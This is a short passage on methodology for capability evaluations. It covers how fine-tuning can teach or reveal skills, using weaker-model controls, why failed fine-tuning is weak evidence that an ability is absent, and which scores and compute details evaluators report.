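Fine-tuning can also make a model look more capable than it was before training. For example, training LLaMA-7B on Goat's million problems would show what the model can learn, not what it could already do. Evaluators can check for this by training a weaker model on the same examples. If it improves just as much, as Ada did with detailed addition, the stronger model probably learned the skill from the examples.

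Whether an evaluator needs to distinguish newly taught skills from existing ones depends on who can train the model. If the model's weights are public, a way to teach it a dangerous skill with little compute is a risk even if the skill is new. If users can only prompt the model, the evaluator needs to know how much of the ability came from the fine-tuning done for the test.

A failed attempt at fine-tuning is weak evidence that an ability is absent. The SFT− model stayed at zero while apparently completing most of the solution, Balter and colleagues' adapters made their models worse, and TinyLoRA did little for Llama and Mistral models that improved with larger adapters. A fine-tuned score shows a level the model has reached, and evaluators can treat it as an upper limit only if they have reason to think nobody else will train the model better.

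Supervised fine-tuning also needs good demonstrations, which may not exist for a task that few experts can do. Reinforcement learning needs answers that an evaluator can check safely and a model that sometimes succeeds, or at least earns partial credit. Results are easier to interpret when evaluators report the prompted score, the fine-tuned score, and the examples, adapter size and compute used for fine-tuning.
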